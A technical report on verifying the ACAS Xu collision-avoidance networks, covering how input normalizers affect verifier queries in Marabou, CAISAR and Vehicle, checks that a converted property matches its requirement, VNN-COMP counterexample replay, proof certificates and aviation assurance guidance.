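Marabou could not run any of the edited networks because it doesn't support the operation that joins the five measurements into a list. Its Python interface, which supports more operations, gave the wrong verdicts on properties 4, 5 and 9 described earlier. It returned each counterexample within about five seconds, while its proofs with normalized bounds had taken 36 to 222 seconds. Alberti and colleagues point to a difference in precision to explain Marabou's wrong verdict on the normalized version of property 10, since CAISAR writes its queries with 64-bit numbers and the networks use 32-bit ones.

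The inconsistency between Marabou and its interface is issue 882 in Marabou's bug tracker, and the CAISAR paper doesn't mention a fix. The tracker also has a similar, earlier report from February 2024 about a file that the C++ and Python readers interpreted differently.

### Converting the property or editing the network

For a fixed rescaling, Vehicle's approach adds no work for the verifier, which receives the original network and normalized bounds, just as it would after a correct conversion by hand. Queries compiled this way would have given PyRAT the same problems as in the "normalized" column, apart from small rounding differences. Compiling all ten properties takes less than half a second in total.

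CAISAR's method doesn't require the normalizer to be reversible. In principle, it can add any operation that both the ONNX format and the verifier support. In practice, Alberti and colleagues limit it to simple arithmetic, because few verifiers support conditional steps. CAISAR can send one specification to nine tools, whereas Vehicle was built around Marabou. Vehicle's newer compiler produces queries in version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, which should allow Vehicle to work with other verifiers. However, the *Marabou Tutorial* of 2026 still describes the format as undergoing a major update.

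The developers disagree about how much CAISAR achieves. Daggitt and colleagues write that CAISAR does not solve the embedding gap and that rival languages cannot, in general, include normalization. This is too strong for ACAS Xu, since CAISAR's version of property 1 contains a complete normalizer and denormalizer. Their objection to merging networks before verification is stronger here, because CAISAR's verifier also analyses a file that never runs on the aircraft. That file still contains the original weights, though, so the added operations are the only new parts to check.

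Both languages remove the need to convert thresholds by hand, but someone still has to type the normalization constants. CAISAR accepts numerical values only in floating point, and its example file writes the output mean to 50 decimal places, the exact value of a 64-bit number. The same file shortens the mean distance to 19,791.0. Vehicle's tutorial has a more serious error in the ownship's speed. Each tool's own ACAS Xu example therefore contains at least one wrong constant, and neither compiler could detect it, because a wrong mean or range still defines a valid function.

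A Vehicle specification can declare a parameter or a dataset and load its value from outside when the compiler runs. Developers could type the normalization constants fewer times by storing the means and ranges in one file that both the specification and the aircraft's software read. The proof cache records a hash of every dataset, so if the constants were in a dataset, changing them would invalidate the old proof.

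## Checking that a converted property means what was intended

Neither Vehicle nor CAISAR can detect a wrong normalization constant, so someone has to compare the converted property with the written requirement and with the software on the aircraft. The checks below do this for property 1. They need the requirement in physical units, runnable code for the deployed normalizer and denormalizer, and the network and property files that the verifier reads.

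### Converting the bounds back

The quickest check is to multiply each bound in the property file by the deployed range for that input, then add the deployed mean. The results should match the numbers in the requirement.

| Condition in the file | In physical units |
|---|---|
| 0.6 ≤ X0 ≤ 0.6798578 | distance from 55,947.691 to 60,760.002 feet |
| −0.5 ≤ X1 ≤ 0.5, and the same for X2 | angles from −π to π radians |
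| 0.45 ≤ X3 ≤ 0.5 | ownship speed from 1,145 to 1,200 feet per second |
| −0.5 ≤ X4 ≤ −0.45 | intruder speed from 0 to 60 feet per second |
| Y0 > 3.9911256 | clear-of-conflict score above 1,499.99998 |

The last row is negated because the file describes a counterexample.

This check finds wrong constants, mistyped bounds, and conversions that someone skipped or did twice. It works only if the constants come from the deployed code. If they came from the property's author, the check would return the original thresholds even if the constants were wrong, as with the shortened mean in CAISAR's example file.

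The check can't detect a normalizer already included in the network file, because it never uses that file. It also depends on the reader knowing that X3 is the ownship's speed. Someone who thought the two speeds came in the other order would label both rows wrongly and might not notice the mistake.

### Finding a point in the region

A box contains at least one point if no lower bound exceeds its upper bound. If the region has constraints that link several inputs, a linear-programming solver can look for a point that satisfies them all.

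The verifier can do the same job. Replacing the output condition with one that any plausible output satisfies, such as Y0 > −1,000,000, should make the verifier return a "counterexample". If it reports a proof instead, either the region is empty or the tool has a fault. A property with several parts needs a point from each part. Property 6, for example, has one region on each side of the ownship, and a mistake could empty one without emptying the other.

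Finding a point in the region rules out a vacuous proof but doesn't show that the region is the intended one. Converting the point back to physical units gives some evidence of whether it is. At the middle of property 1's region, the intruder is 58,354 feet away and flying at 30 feet per second, and the ownship is flying at 1,172.5 feet per second. If the distance came back as 0.64 feet instead, that would suggest that someone had converted the bounds twice.

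### Running known encounters

This check starts with encounters chosen using only the requirement and expressed in feet, radians and feet per second. The deployed normalizer converts them, and the property file should then include each encounter that the requirement includes and exclude the rest. The table gives six encounters for property 1.

| Distance | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | X0 | X3 | X4 | In the region? |
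|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58,000 | 1,170 | 30 | 0.6341 | 0.4727 | −0.4750 | yes |
| 55,950 | 1,146 | 59 | 0.6000 | 0.4509 | −0.4508 | yes |
| 60,750 | 1,199 | 1 | 0.6797 | 0.4991 | −0.4992 | yes |
| 55,900 | 1,170 | 30 | 0.5992 | 0.4727 | −0.4750 | no |
| 58,000 | 1,140 | 30 | 0.6341 | 0.4455 | −0.4750 | no |
| 58,000 | 1,170 | 65 | 0.6341 | 0.4727 | −0.4458 | no |

If the author had used 60,760 as the distance range, the file would wrongly include the encounter at 55,900 feet and exclude the one at 60,750. The closer the encounters are to the bounds, the smaller the errors the test can find. Here, the test would miss a distance bound that was up to 2.3 feet too high or 47 feet too low.

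The same encounters can test the network file. For each one, running the file on the converted inputs and converting its outputs back to their original units should give the same five scores as the deployed pipeline, apart from rounding. A difference can come from a wrong file, a normalizer applied twice, inputs in the wrong order or wrong output constants. Comparing only the recommended advisories would miss an error in the output mean, because that error shifts all five scores equally.

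Some encounters are poor tests because they can make a conversion error hard to detect. An angle of zero becomes zero whether the code divides by 2π or by 360, and a distance equal to the mean becomes zero whatever range the code divides by. If the two physical speeds are equal, a swap is harder to notice. An angle of 1 radian and a heading of −2 radians would work for all six encounters in the table.

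Comparing normalized inputs is more informative than comparing scores because a ReLU network can give the same output for different inputs. If the normalizer rescales each input separately, two encounters that differ in every input are enough to determine all five means and ranges. Two more encounters, one beyond 60,760 feet and one with an angle just past π, would show whether the deployed code clips distances and how it wraps angles.

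The score comparison doesn't use the property file, so the inclusion test is also needed to detect a wrong threshold.

### Replaying a counterexample

MathWorks proved property 1 for all 45 networks, so a reported counterexample to it would probably come from a faulty conversion or tool. A replay can locate the fault by converting the counterexample to feet, radians and feet per second, checking these values against the written requirement, and then running the whole deployed pipeline on them.

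If the encounter falls outside the requirement, the region in the property file is too large or in the wrong place. If it falls inside but scores 1,500 or less, the cause may be the output limit, the network file or rounding. If it falls inside and scores above 1,500, the deployed software violates the requirement. The replay has to start from the physical values, because feeding the verifier's normalized numbers straight into the network would skip the deployed normalizer.

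VNN-COMP does skip it, because the competition has no deployed pipeline to test. According to Ladner and colleagues, the organisers discard any outputs that the tool reported and run the network file themselves, using fixed versions of ONNX, ONNX Runtime (the software that executes the file) and Python. If the inputs are within the stated bounds, the computed outputs decide the result:

- If the outputs also satisfy the file exactly, the counterexample earns full points and proves wrong any tool that reported a proof.
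- If they satisfy it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points but can't be used to penalise another tool.

For the clear-of-conflict output, 0.0001 corresponds to about 0.04 points of score. The second category allows for rounding differences between machines. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. They scored that year's results twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of 0.000001. On the regular track, the tolerance raised incorrect results from 62 to 495 and reduced accepted proofs by the same number, 433.

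Replaying counterexamples is effective at catching faulty tools. In 2026, a last-minute bug in the verifier Agate corrupted counterexamples after the tool had found them. The organisers recorded 955 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for Agate and credited it with no violations.

The same test would not catch a conversion error. Suppose the distance bound for property 1 were 0.5 instead of 0.6, and a tool found an input with a distance of 0.55 and a high score. The input would satisfy the file's constraints, and running the network on it would reproduce the score, so the tool would earn its 10 points. But 0.55 represents 52,935 feet, and the requirement applies only to distances of at least 55,947.691 feet.

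### Proving the property in two forms

A user can check Property 1 by giving the verifier either normalized bounds and the original network, or physical bounds and a network that includes the normalizer. If the verdicts differ, at least one version is wrong or the tool has a fault, as with Marabou's Python interface in CAISAR's experiment.

Agreement is weaker evidence, because two different regions can both satisfy the limit of 1,500, so both versions may be "proved" even if one conversion is wrong. If both versions take their constants from the same faulty source, they will share the error. It helps to take one set of constants from the network's original header and the other from the deployed code.

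A more sensitive check is to compare the highest score that each version allows. To find it, the user changes the limit and reruns the verifier, narrowing the interval between the highest limit that fails and the lowest that the verifier can prove. The two versions should give nearly the same maximum, while a region in the wrong place would usually give a different one. Narrowing an interval of 1,500 points to less than 1.5 by repeated halving takes about ten runs per version, which is practical for ACAS Xu but may not be for a network that takes hours to verify.

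### Planting a violation

A proof is more convincing if the same process also finds a violation when one exists. The simplest way to test this is to tighten the requirement and keep the network unchanged. Suppose the deployed pipeline gives a clear-of-conflict score of 21 for an encounter in the region. If the limit is lowered from 1,500 to 20, the verifier must find a violation. If someone had forgotten to convert the limit, the property file would allow scores up to about 7,487, and the verifier would probably report a proof.

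The violation could be anywhere in the region, so this test says little about the edges. Changing a copy of the network makes it possible to choose the place. Let c be the normalized inputs for an encounter, calculated with the deployed normalizer. Adding

K × ReLU(w − Σ|zᵢ − cᵢ|)

to the clear-of-conflict output raises it by Kw at c and leaves it unchanged wherever the differences from c add up to w or more. Since |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a), this takes eleven extra ReLU nodes and a connection that carries the inputs past the original layers. With w = 0.01 and K = 1,000, the score rises by about 3,740 points at c.

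For example, a violation could be planted at an encounter where the intruder is 58,000 feet away, the ownship speed is 1,190 and the intruder speed is 30. A property file made with the normalizer copied from Vehicle's tutorial would cover ownship speeds only up to about 1,154. The added term is zero throughout that region, so the verifier would still report a proof, which would expose the error. Planting one violation near each end of each input's range would test the whole box.

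A narrow violation reveals small errors but requires a very steep change in the output, which can cause numerical problems. The test also does not check whether the original network file matches the deployed one, because the violation is added to whichever file the user chose.

The competition uses planted violations to test verifiers. Its SoundnessBench benchmark contains counterexamples that standard search methods struggle to find. In 2025, every instance in it had a counterexample, so a report of "proved" probably indicated a bug. Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns 100 logic puzzles with known answers into networks. Half of the puzzles have a solution.

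Known violations help reveal unsound verifiers, but some benchmarks contain almost none. A benchmark for vision transformers, a type of image network, excludes most instances with a known adversarial example, and its creators warn that it may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. By contrast, a benchmark based on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, is designed so that about 18% of its instances are violated.

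### Why "proved" needs more scrutiny

Anyone with the network can check a counterexample in a fraction of a second by running the network on that one input. A proof covers infinitely many inputs, so testing some of them can refute it but not confirm it. In the competition, people usually discover a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) reports that an optimization program used by Marabou could return "infeasible", which counts as a proof, on instances that were expected to have counterexamples. The team behind the rival verifier α,β-CROWN helped discover the fault.

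Some tools also report "unsat" without an exhaustive proof. SobolBox samples the network, searches for its most extreme outputs and reports "unsat" if none of them violates the property. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", since the search can miss the true extremes. NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The verdict alone doesn't distinguish these results from exhaustive proofs, so an engineer needs to know which method produced it.

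For a counterexample, the physical replay is usually enough. For a proof, all the other checks are worth doing.

### What a proof certificate establishes

Some verifiers, including Marabou, can support a "proved" verdict with a proof certificate that a separate program can check. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that only the checker then has to be reliable, so there is no need to verify the verifier itself, which is usually too complex for that.

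Marabou's certificates use Farkas witnesses, which are lists of multipliers. Multiplying the inequalities by these multipliers and adding the results produces a contradiction, so no input can satisfy all the inequalities. For a ReLU network, the certificate must also cover the cases where each relevant node is on or off.

The braking network shows how little this has to do with the conversion. With the wrong mean, the verifier proved that y = max(0, 0.1 − z) is at least 0.5 for −0.6 ≤ z ≤ −0.4. A certificate for this proof would cover two cases:

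- If the node is off, 0.1 − z ≤ 0, so z is at least 0.1. That contradicts z ≤ −0.4.
- If the node is on, y + z = 0.1. A counterexample needs y < 0.5 and z ≤ −0.4, which add up to y + z < 0.1, another contradiction.

A checker would correctly accept both arguments, because no input in that region violates the condition. The car still brakes too gently between 10 and 20 metres, but the problem described in the certificate doesn't include those distances.

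A certificate supports only Ξ(f), the first of the three lemmas, but the conversion belongs to the second. Detecting a wrong conversion would require a proof that includes both the deployed normalizer and the original requirement.

Certificates are also still uncommon. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them from competition entrants as a longer-term goal, so a "proved" result in the 2026 competition did not have to include one.

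### Recording the normalizer with the proof

A proof about an aircraft applies to one combination of requirement, normalizer, network and denormalizer. If only the network and property files are recorded, a change elsewhere in the system can go unnoticed. Suppose a software update makes the sensors report distances in metres, but nobody updates the normalizer. For an intruder 58,000 feet away, the normalizer then receives 17,678, and the network receives −0.035 instead of 0.634. Both files given to the verifier are unchanged, so their hashes still match those recorded for the old proof.

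The record therefore needs a hash of the normalization code and constants, and the units the code expects. It should also include the versions of the verifier and the software that runs the network, since these can change a verdict close to the limit. Keeping the test encounters with the record lets developers rerun them after every update. In the example with metres, the encounters would expose the error only if they entered the system before the sensor software converted their data.

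Putting the normalizer in the ONNX file keeps its version matched to the network's, but the file's meaning can still be unclear. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX does not formally define what its operations compute. For example, the documentation for addition refers readers to other software for the rules on combining arrays of different shapes.

Those rules can change what a normalizer computes. Under the usual convention, subtracting a row of five means from a row of five measurements gives five differences. If someone stores the means as a column, the same subtraction gives a five-by-five table, which a network that accepts several inputs at once could treat as five separate encounters.

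A working group in the ONNX community has begun writing a Safety-Related Profile, a version of the format for safety-related systems. Cordeiro and colleagues described the effort in 2025 as "still embryonic", but expected that it might resolve some of these ambiguities. A precise definition of subtraction and division would help different tools interpret a normalizer the same way, but it wouldn't reveal a wrong constant, such as 19,791.0 in place of 19,791.091.

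### Aviation guidance

For an aircraft, it matters whether the normalizer counts as part of the item the developer has to assure. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. It published the proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes it as a generic framework, with a second proposal planned for 2026 to apply it to particular areas of aviation.

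EASA's public summary of the proposal doesn't specify where preprocessing belongs. EASA's wider framework puts the trained model inside a larger unit, the "AI/ML constituent", and requires developers to define that unit's operating conditions. This seems to favour including the normalizer. Operating conditions for ACAS Xu would naturally be in feet and radians, and they can limit what the network receives only if someone also assures the code that converts the inputs.

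The aviation industry is writing its own standard for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE, a European standards body, calls it ED-324, and its partner SAE International calls it ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still listed ED-324 as under development. EUROCAE's list of the working group's projects gives June 2027 as the target for a companion document with supporting information.

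A developer can settle whether the normalizer is part of what gets verified by stating requirements for a unit that takes physical measurements as input. MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* separates the competition's properties from requirements for the "AI constituent" and for the whole system, which it tests in simulated encounters. MathWorks' networks take inputs in feet and radians, so the part being verified already includes the normalizer.

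The original lookup table also relied on surrounding code, which had to interpolate between its entries. MathWorks warns that a wrong interpolation method can lead to collisions. Checking every table entry would not have revealed an interpolation error, just as verifying the network alone doesn't reveal a faulty normalizer.
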